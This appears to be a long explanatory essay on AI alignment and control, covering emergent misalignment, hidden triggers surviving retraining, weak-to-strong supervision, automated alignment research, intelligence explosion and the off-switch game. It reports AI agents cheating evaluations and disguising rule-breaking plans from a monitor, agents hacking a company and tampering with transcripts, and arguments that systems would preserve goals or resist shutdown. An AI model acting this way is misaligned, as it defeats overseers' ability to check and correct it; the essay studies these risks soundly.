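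Not every small flaw in the training data makes a model broadly misaligned. The experimenters mostly used data they had deliberately filled with bad answers. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

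### Evolution and contraception

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar describes humans as vehicles that natural selection created for their DNA. Natural selection made sex pleasurable, which led people to reproduce, but people were clever enough to invent contraception and get the pleasure without the offspring. If humans can get around nature's ends, a superintelligence should be able to get around ours.

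The comparison fits the steps of training closely. Reproduction corresponds to the score, and desire for sex to the disposition that scored well. Before contraception, satisfying the desire usually served reproduction too, so selection did not have to produce a creature that cared about spreading its genes. Contraception created a new situation in which people could satisfy the desire without reproducing. People who use it may understand evolutionary theory well, but the theory gives them no reason to want more children. A superintelligence might likewise know exactly what its makers wanted and pursue something else.

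Natural selection isn't a maker and has no purposes, so nobody's intention failed when people invented contraception, and the example can't show an intelligent designer losing control. But the comparison needs only a process that selects for one thing and produces a creature that pursues another. Gradient descent could do that too, whatever the person running it intends. Some might also argue that human genes have done fairly well so far, since about eight billion people are alive.

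In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes a related argument based on evolution. Natural selection changed human genes slowly, but humans could learn within a lifetime and teach each other, so their abilities grew enormously in a period that is tiny by evolutionary standards. Some writers expect AI to make a similar jump, called a sharp left turn, and outgrow its makers' training. Pope replies that developers would have to recreate the conditions for the human jump by deliberately building a learning process inside the AI with no human values in its objective, giving it roughly billions of times more optimising power than the outer training process, and letting it run without supervision. Developers can also inspect a model, stop the training run, change the data and try again, whereas evolution could not look inside a human brain or intervene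 when humans began to behave unexpectedly.

Pope imagines a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. When its cars blow up, we learn nothing about the safety of other companies' cars. One reply is that if the company had also built the best cars in the world, its record would at least show that making excellent cars doesn't require making safe ones. Others point out that AI has moved somewhat closer to Pope's conditions since he wrote. Models now often reason at length before they answer, so part of the search for a solution happens inside the model after training. These replies weaken Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence at all, but not his observation that developers can intervene, which is a real difference between evolution and AI training that researchers can test.

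Agar himself thinks the contraception example makes the control problem look harder than it is. He accepts that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that aimed to wipe out humanity, but that doesn't show that one is likely to form this goal. He also expects machines to gradually acquire agency, the ability to plan and act in the world. When IBM's program Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Developers would therefore encounter many clumsy agents before any sophisticated one, and he expects progress in AI to solve the control problem, much as progress in batteries gives electric cars a longer range.

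AI systems have indeed become agents gradually, and developers have had years to study weaker ones, but an OpenAI model still hacked another company during testing. The comparison with batteries also leaves out the difficulty of measuring a model's goals. An engineer can measure a battery's range by driving the car until it stops, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

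### Inspecting and retraining

Evidence from emergent misalignment initially seems to favour Pope. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned by learning insecure code, and after 200 good examples it no longer showed misalignment on their tests. The toxic persona component also let them tell misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes it revealed misalignment before the models' answers did. A developer who can find a fault early and remove it with 200 examples has a kind of control that was absent from natural selection.

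Later experiments make the repair look less secure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an openly available model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The first round of risky advice misaligned the model, and 40 examples of safe advice realigned it. A second round of risky advice then seemed to have no effect. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. They conclude that both the damage and the repair depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

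More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that retraining can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless conversation. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told the model to write its answers to the same questions as text strings in Python, a format resembling the bad training examples, 22.3% were misaligned. For the newer GPT-4.1, the share rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%.

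In another of their experiments, which used fish as the cue, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. Fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient made up 20% of these, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Fine-tuning on good examples afterwards did not fully solve the problem either. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could still pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code.

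These repairs did reduce misbehaviour, even when the cue was present. But the researchers knew which cue to test because they had planted it, whereas the developers of a commercial model would have to guess, from everything in their training data, that they should test fishing trips. Their ability to inspect and retrain the model is useful to the extent that they know what to test.

In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced a method that automates this search by looking for whole categories of user requests that reliably lead a model to violate its intended character. It can show where a model departs from what its makers wrote down, but it doesn't measure how often Claude keeps to its constitution overall, because it deliberately looks for requests on which the model fails. Other work listed on the same research blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less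 aligned solutions than single agents did, so makers who had tested only single agents could overestimate how aligned a team would be.

### When makers cannot judge the answers

All of these tests depend on somebody who can recognise a bad answer. The makers of a superintelligence often could not do this, because the system would be better than they are at the tasks they had to grade. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem with existing models, using a weak model in place of the human supervisors and a strong model in place of the superhuman system.

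The weak model first learns a task from correct answers. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model, the student, trains on those labels. A second copy of the strong model trains on correct answers, which shows how well it could have done with perfect supervision. Researchers call this the ceiling. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

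Share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or three quarters, of the gap. EleutherAI, an AI research group, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would recover none of it. A positive result means the student is more accurate than its supervisor.

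This is possible because the strong model may already know how to do the task from pre-training, so the labels only have to indicate which task is intended. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they changed the training to let it be more confident in answers that differed from the weaker model's. Results were much poorer on predicting which answers ChatGPT users would prefer, a task close to the one companies rely on to align their models.

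Progress since then has been impressive on some measures. In the April 2026 experiment in which some agents cheated, two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on while developing it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, it brought no statistically significant improvement. The company suggests this may be because the trial was an early one that tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

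Le and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters (the students) on the judgements of much smaller ones (the teachers), then tested whether the students' gains carried over to different data. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new examples from the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. The researchers improved results by keeping the student's internal representations close to those it had before the training, a method that was best or equal best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even so, one student was 2.61 points worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

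The share recovered can also mislead. If the ceiling is barely above the supervisor, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so even a small gain can produce a very large percentage. Le and colleagues report one value of 1537.5% for a student whose gains did not carry over to another dataset.

These results may not apply to a superintelligence for other reasons too. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the weak and strong models in such experiments often differ only in size, whereas future systems may also reason and plan differently from their supervisors. Burns and colleagues add that current models' training data includes plenty of human-level work. It may be easier to bring out an ability that people have demonstrated many times than one that no person has. Finally, researchers can calculate the share recovered only because they have the correct answers.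 On a task that no human could check, they would know neither the student's true score nor the ceiling. The makers of a superintelligence could therefore use a method that had worked on weaker models, but they could not measure whether it had worked again.

### Giving the repair work to AI

Developers are in a stronger position when an alignment failure is easy enough to measure, as many of today's still are. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could do the inspecting and retraining. They chose ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and found several public tests for each. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours.

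The researchers scored a method on each test by the fraction of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be about 0.57, but the geometric mean would be 0.4. A method that made no improvement on one test would score zero overall. This made it harder for an agent to score well by fixing a failure in one setting and neglecting it in another.

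Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also improved results on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. This comparison somewhat favors the agents. Each of the 28 researchers in the full study had up to eight hours to propose an idea and no chance to revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have been lucky.

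Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. So in this experiment, people mainly contributed the choice of failures, the tests and the rules. They still had considerable influence because the agents worked towards whatever the tests measured, but this also made the quality of the tests very important. When agents worked on only one test for a failure, the improvement did not generalise to other tests.

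The agents posted their results in a shared forum. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the forum reduced the share of the gap that the agents closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is weak evidence that agents can accumulate knowledge outside their own training, as humans do through culture, so it is relevant to the argument over evolution. Pope could fairly answer that the agents did so under supervision, since a monitor checked the code of every method before it ran.

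The monitor was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and a second check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score through random variation. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

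In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated conversations covering the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, had closed 72%. So a weaker model could do much of the work of aligning a slightly stronger one, at least where people had already described the failures. The 72% also shows that a leading developer released a model that still fell well short of a perfect score on failures the developer knew how to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that other failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test, and that it hasn't checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

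Tests for known failures are useful even when training has not worked. For example, a company might train a model to do only what it is authorised to do, then find in internal tests that the model sometimes goes further. The training has not given the model the disposition the company wanted, but the company has found out in time to cancel the release. The makers of a superintelligence might not have that option, since it could recognise a test and behave well until its release.

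## When AI systems build the next AI systems

Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so one AI system was helping to shape a more capable one. In 1965, Good expected machines to take over this work entirely and concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. After such an acceleration, many generations of AI could separate a ruling superintelligence from the last system that people built themselves.

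A superintelligence built by other AI systems would still have its causal origin in human work, however many steps came between. In the same way, a woman's great-great-grandparents are among the causes of her existence, although none of them had her in mind. Whether people would also have authorship or control depends on what they did in each generation of AI systems. They might set the aim, do the work or check the result, and these roles don't matter equally.

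Suppose a publisher wants to bring out a Japanese novel in English. She chooses the book, pays a translator and asks an editor who reads both languages to compare the versions. She writes none of the translation, but she can still decide whether it has footnotes. If she can't read Japanese herself and dismisses the editor, the translator could leave out a chapter and she might never find out. She loses much more control by giving up the check than by handing over the work.

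An AI agent that does AI research has more discretion than a compiler. Programmers have used compilers for decades to turn their instructions into machine code that hardly anyone reads, and nobody concludes that compilers created the world's software. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that some people see AI research by AI in the same way, as a mundane extension of existing software tools. But a good compiler preserves the meaning of what the programmer wrote, while an agent asked to make a training run more stable has to choose among many possible changes, and the instruction doesn't settle which one to make.

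### Who does the work

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

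Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its research and development that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands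 to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The agents still need help, and over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These companies are measuring themselves with data that only they have. A company may want to look advanced to investors and harmless to regulators, and the definitions leave some room for interpretation. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed it. In a later poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four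 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, and OpenAI describes its own measurements as preliminary.

### Setting the aim and checking the result

People still set the aims at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says its staff choose the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. Anthropic reports that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals.

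The gap may be closing. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion (the best model in November 2025) 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's (April 2026) 64% of the time. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

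An aim also determines less of the result as the work done to achieve it grows. "Make the next model better at biology without making it less honest" determines a good deal if the person who wrote it designs every experiment. But if she gives it to agents that make thousands of choices on her behalf, those choices may determine most of what matters. The agent that managed a research leader's correspondence had the same freedom, and it turned away her students.

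People already struggle to keep up with checking AI's work. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful, since engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude now often reviews code that Claude wrote, and two copies of a model may well overlook the same things. Both companies also use AI to judge whether their agents' tasks succeeded, so some of the figures above depend on those judgments.

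The essay *My picture of the present in AI* says it has become more common for nobody, including the AI systems, to understand well how a piece of code works or what it assumes. For much of AI R&D this isn't catastrophic, according to the essay, and that seems right for a tool that plots graphs. It would be more serious in the code that determines which answers a successor is rewarded for.

Chan and colleagues worry that people who take less part in the research will lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. The records an investigator would want to read may also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

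### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

The faster new generations of AI arrive, the less time people have to check each one. Going from a new generation every year to one every week would cut that time from months to days.

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They estimate that if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as it does today, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The loop could slow down because ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more.

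For these reasons, Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the computing power stopped growing. In a simplified form, their condition is:

*return to research* × *research gained per unit of capability* × *capability gained from better algorithms* > 1

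From existing data, they estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must be above 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If productivity quadrupled over that period, as the Anthropic staff's own estimates suggest, each point raised it by about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). The researchers think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. On this rough calculation, the loop does not yet sustain itself. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration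 in the near future.

Anthropic similarly said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the eightfold increase in code that the effective output of Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled. Both could be true, because a laboratory's overall pace also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the labour would have to go about five times faster to double overall progress. Kwa's result also assumes that the code is as good as it used to be, but *My picture of the present in AI* describes it as generally sloppier.

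AI progress has accelerated, but the timing doesn't obviously suggest that AI systems doing research caused it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) observes that current evaluations do not show how improving AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

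Chan and colleagues take the prospect more seriously than these figures alone would suggest, because they also consider full automation. They cite estimates that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Such an acceleration would probably be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to come first in work that is easy to verify, such as software and mathematics. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This task can be scored by timing the program, but nobody has a similarly simple test of whether a successor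 shares its makers' intentions. AI could therefore become much better at building successors before anyone, human or AI, became much better at checking them.

### What twenty generations might keep

A simple model shows how small losses could add up. Suppose the makers begin with a hundred separate intentions, such as that the system should be honest with users and should not deceive its supervisors. Each generation passes on a share *r* of whatever it received. After *n* generations, the share of the original intentions that remains is:

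*r* × *r* × … × *r* = *r*ⁿ

If *r* is 0.95, each generation loses 5%, which may look acceptable to the people testing it. But 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36, so after 20 generations only about 36 of the hundred intentions are left. If somebody checks every generation and repairs 80% of each loss, the loss falls to 1% and *r* rises to 0.99. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82, about 82 of the hundred intentions then survive, more than twice as many, even though the checkers repair only about four in a hundred at each step. To keep 90% over 20 generations, *r* would have to be about 0.995.

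These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *r* or knows how to count intentions. The model also assumes that every generation loses the same share and that the losses are independent, and either assumption could fail.

The share of intentions lost in each generation could grow. Anthropic considers a future in which today's rare misalignment compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood. If the loss started at 1% and doubled with each generation, only 72% of the intentions would remain after five generations, compared with 95% if it stayed at 1%. Checks by AI systems may repair none of the loss that matters most if the checkers have inherited the same fault as the system they inspect.

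Developers can, however, train each generation on the document in which they first set out their intentions, rather than on the previous generation's version of them. A medieval scribe who copied from the original manuscript similarly avoided earlier scribes' mistakes and added only his own. The losses would not then multiply, and the twentieth system might be about as faithful as the first. This works as long as the interpretation of the document doesn't drift. If each generation of AI interprets it when grading the next, the way it is applied can change even if the words stay the same.

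The model also leaves out recovery and revision. A later, more capable system might understand the makers' intentions better than an earlier one did. The makers might also drop some of those intentions on reflection, and would not count them as lost.

### Why a system might preserve its goals

There is also an argument that *r* would rise towards 1 without any human effort. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in 2008, and Bostrom makes a similar one in *Superintelligence*, where he calls a system's tendency to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity". Suppose a system aims to protect the Amazon rainforest and is about to design its successor. If the successor cared about something else, the forest would lose its most capable protector. So to protect the forest, the system should build a successor with the same aim. This holds even if the system doesn't fear change and isn't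 attached to itself, as long as its aim extends into the future and it understands what a successor with a different aim would do.

If the argument is right, what makers put into an early system could last much longer than their own part in the work. This would be reassuring if the system had the aim they intended, but its successors would inherit the aim it actually had. Suppose its makers had scored it on satellite pictures, and it had learned to make land look green from above. Its successors would be better at doing that, perhaps with plantations where the forest used to be. In the model, if the first generation lost 5% of the intentions and all later ones copied perfectly, 95% would remain after 20 generations. Whether that is a good result depends on what was in the missing 5%. If it included the willingness to accept correction, people might never be able to restore it.

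A system acting to preserve a mistaken aim would also have a reason to interfere with the checks, which would make the most serious errors the hardest to repair. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

Makers might use the same tendency to their advantage. If they managed to build a system that really wanted people to be able to correct it, that system would have a reason to build successors that wanted the same. An early success in corrigibility, even a small one, could therefore matter more than a larger one later.

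However, the argument may not apply to systems like today's. It assumes a stable aim, and a model that gives misaligned answers when a user mentions a fishing trip, but not a road trip, doesn't clearly have one. Even a system with a stable aim might not be able to pass it on. If it trained its successor by gradient descent, it would face the same difficulty as human makers, because it could not simply write its aim into billions of numbers. It would be more capable than they are, but its successor would be more capable too. A system that understood this might refuse to build a successor, and Anthropic mentions the possibility that models would be wise enough to halt development if they could not solve the alignment problem.

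For now, people can change how a successor learns, whatever the current system might prefer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. More time between generations would let people repair more of what each generation loses and look for mistaken aims before any system is good enough at building successors to make those aims permanent.

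## Correcting or stopping a system more capable than its makers

If a mistaken aim gets past every check during development, people have to correct or stop the system after release. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, argued in his 2025 paper *Control Inversion* that nobody could do this to a superintelligence. He concluded that it would absorb people's power instead of adding to it. A tool gives its owner more power, but Aguirre expects AI to do so less and less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. The winner of the race to superintelligence would then merely decide "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world".

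### Five things people would have to be able to do

Aguirre requires five properties for meaningful human control: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. This list is more practical than tracking and tracing, because each property corresponds to something people must be able to do.

Comprehensibility requires the engineers to follow what the system is doing, and why, well enough to notice a problem. Speed makes this harder. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview with Aguirre, the host Spencer Greenberg imagines an AI agent that does 20,000 things while its owner sleeps. Checking each one for a minute would take her 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and the next batch would arrive in the morning. She could read a summary instead, but if she could not understand the agent's real reasons, she could not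 tell a faithful summary from a misleading one.

Changing a system's goal requires people to agree on a new one, get the system to adopt it and confirm that it has. Confirmation is already difficult with current models because retraining can hide a fault instead of removing it, as it did in the experiments with insecure code. A fast system can also do a lot towards the old goal while people debate the new one. If it works 50 times as fast as people do, it does about four years of work, by human standards, during a month of parliamentary debate.

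Behavioural boundaries are limits that apply whatever a system's goal is, such as never cutting off power to a hospital. People have to think of them in advance and word them well. A system that understands the power grid better than they do could keep the hospital connected but let its electricity bill rise until the hospital has to close wards.

To override a decision, someone has to see it before it takes effect, recognise that it is bad and cancel it. Many decisions on a power grid take effect within a second. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, might not work for AI agents. Rolling back a database can't undo the harm a blackout has done to someone on a ventilator at home.

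Emergency shutdown requires people to know when to use it and to be able to manage afterwards, though it seems to be the least demanding way to control a system because a switch works whether or not the person pressing it understands the machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three requirements for human intervention: enough information, enough time and a workable means of stopping the activity. It adds that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. If nobody remembers how to balance the grid by hand, for example, the government may tolerate a lot of misbehaviour by the system before it chooses a national blackout.

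### The slow chief executive

Aguirre argues that people could not keep these abilities. He describes control as inherently adversarial, so humans would be in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He also argues that control would fail even if the system were perfectly aligned, because the difference in speed and depth of thought is too large. Finally, he thinks commercial and political competition would undermine any controls people built.

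Aguirre illustrates his argument about aligned systems with a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company lives through 400 hours, or almost 17 days. In Jack Clark's retelling in *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff mean well but can't wait that long for each answer, so they develop procedures that bypass her. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race Aguirre criticises, calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

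In the interview, Aguirre imagines that he thinks a thousand times faster than his employer, who has asked him to invent a fusion reactor. If he asks whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100 and she takes one minute to reply, the wait feels to him like nearly 17 hours. He would probably decide most such questions himself, and designing a reactor consists largely of such decisions. In his more extreme version, the reader is a new AI loyal to its creator, a potted fern that has left some notes and can answer one question a week.

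The argument about competition appears in his earlier essay, *Keep The Future Human*, in the chapter "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?" (Aguirre uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.) A chief executive whose competitors let AI make fast decisions can't keep making slow ones, and neither can a military commander whose enemy has done the same. In this scenario, the AI's advice is repeatedly good, and people hand over control one sensible step at a time until their job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead".

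### Slowing the system down

The fern comparison understates what humans can do. Unlike a fern, the employer can say that she wants 10 gigawatts, read a summary of the design and recognise many kinds of failure that she couldn't have prevented herself. Aguirre could answer that the gap will keep growing until the comparison fits. That may be true, but his claim would then depend on the size of the gap, and people might keep useful control over systems that are much more capable than they are but far less capable than the extreme he describes.

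Speed also matters less if the fast party has to wait. A computer that plays chess by post may find its move in a second, but it must still wait for its opponent's reply before moving again. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the immediate danger comes from an AI's degree of control over critical infrastructure, rather than from its intelligence. It recommends that governments and companies use chokepoints where the system must wait for authorisation.

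Suppose people need 1,000 days to design a power station and then 200 days to get the permits. A system that thinks 50 times faster finishes the design in 20 days, but the permits still take 200. The whole project takes 220 days instead of 1,200, so it is only about five and a half times faster. In a simulation, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* likewise found that adding chokepoints substantially reduced the advantage of intelligence. The most intelligent agents lost proportionally the most, because slower agents would have spent much of the waiting time on unproductive searching anyway.

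The proposal answers the argument from speed well, but the argument from competition less well. Some chokepoints are people, whom a system could try to persuade. According to the proposal, the system would still have to get through the remaining institutional and technical barriers. But a government whose permits take 200 days may also abolish them without any persuasion from the system when a rival's permits take only 20 days.

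People can also control a fast system without approving each action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions limited permissions, automated monitoring and response procedures tested in advance. A household circuit breaker similarly cuts the current before anyone could reach the switch. But the breaker works because excess current is easy to measure, whereas the makers of a superintelligence would need a safeguard that detects subtly harmful plans.

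AI developers can also inspect, copy and rerun their systems, which no chief executive can do with her staff. In a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI researcher Sam Marks agrees with the optimists that aligning neural networks has several advantages over aligning humans.

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* allows that developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems (ones mathematically proven to behave as specified), if they expanded capability gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His case is therefore stronger as a prediction about the present race than as a claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable by nature.

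His premise that control is adversarial is also open to doubt, because a system that wanted people to be able to correct it would not be their opponent.

### The off-switch game

A system can have a reason to resist shutdown without any fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) sets out a simple model of when a robot would leave its off switch alone. Given a possible action, the robot can take it immediately and bypass the human, propose it and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off.

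The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is. If she always judges correctly and asking her takes no time or resources, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives. She lets the robot go ahead when the action is good for her and stops it when the action is bad, and both serve the robot's goal. If the robot thinks both cases are possible, proposing is strictly better, even if the robot is very confident about which one is true.

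People do make mistakes, and a simplified version with numbers shows what follows. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. The human misjudges the action with probability *e*, whichever kind it is. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

If it defers, the human approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and wrongly approves a bad one with probability *e*:

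10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*

Deferring is better than acting when 10*p* − 10*e* is greater than 20*p* − 10, which simplifies to *e* < 1 − *p*. The table gives the values for a human who is wrong one time in ten.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if *e* = 0.1 | Deferring beats acting if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
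| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

The limit has a simple meaning. If the robot acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so it has a reason to defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is. At *p* = 0.6, a fairly careless supervisor will do. At *p* = 0.95, she has to be right more than 95% of the time. As the machine's judgement overtakes ours, this reason to defer disappears. (If the action is more likely bad than good, the robot's best alternative is to switch itself off, and deferring beats that when *e* is below *p*.)

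Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this problem. Their own example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. The human allows an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *β* measures how unreliable she is. If *β* is 5, an action worth −10 gets past her about 12% of the time, but an action worth −50 gets past her only about once in 22,000 times. A robot with better everyday judgement than hers might still benefit from a supervisor who almost never misses a disaster.

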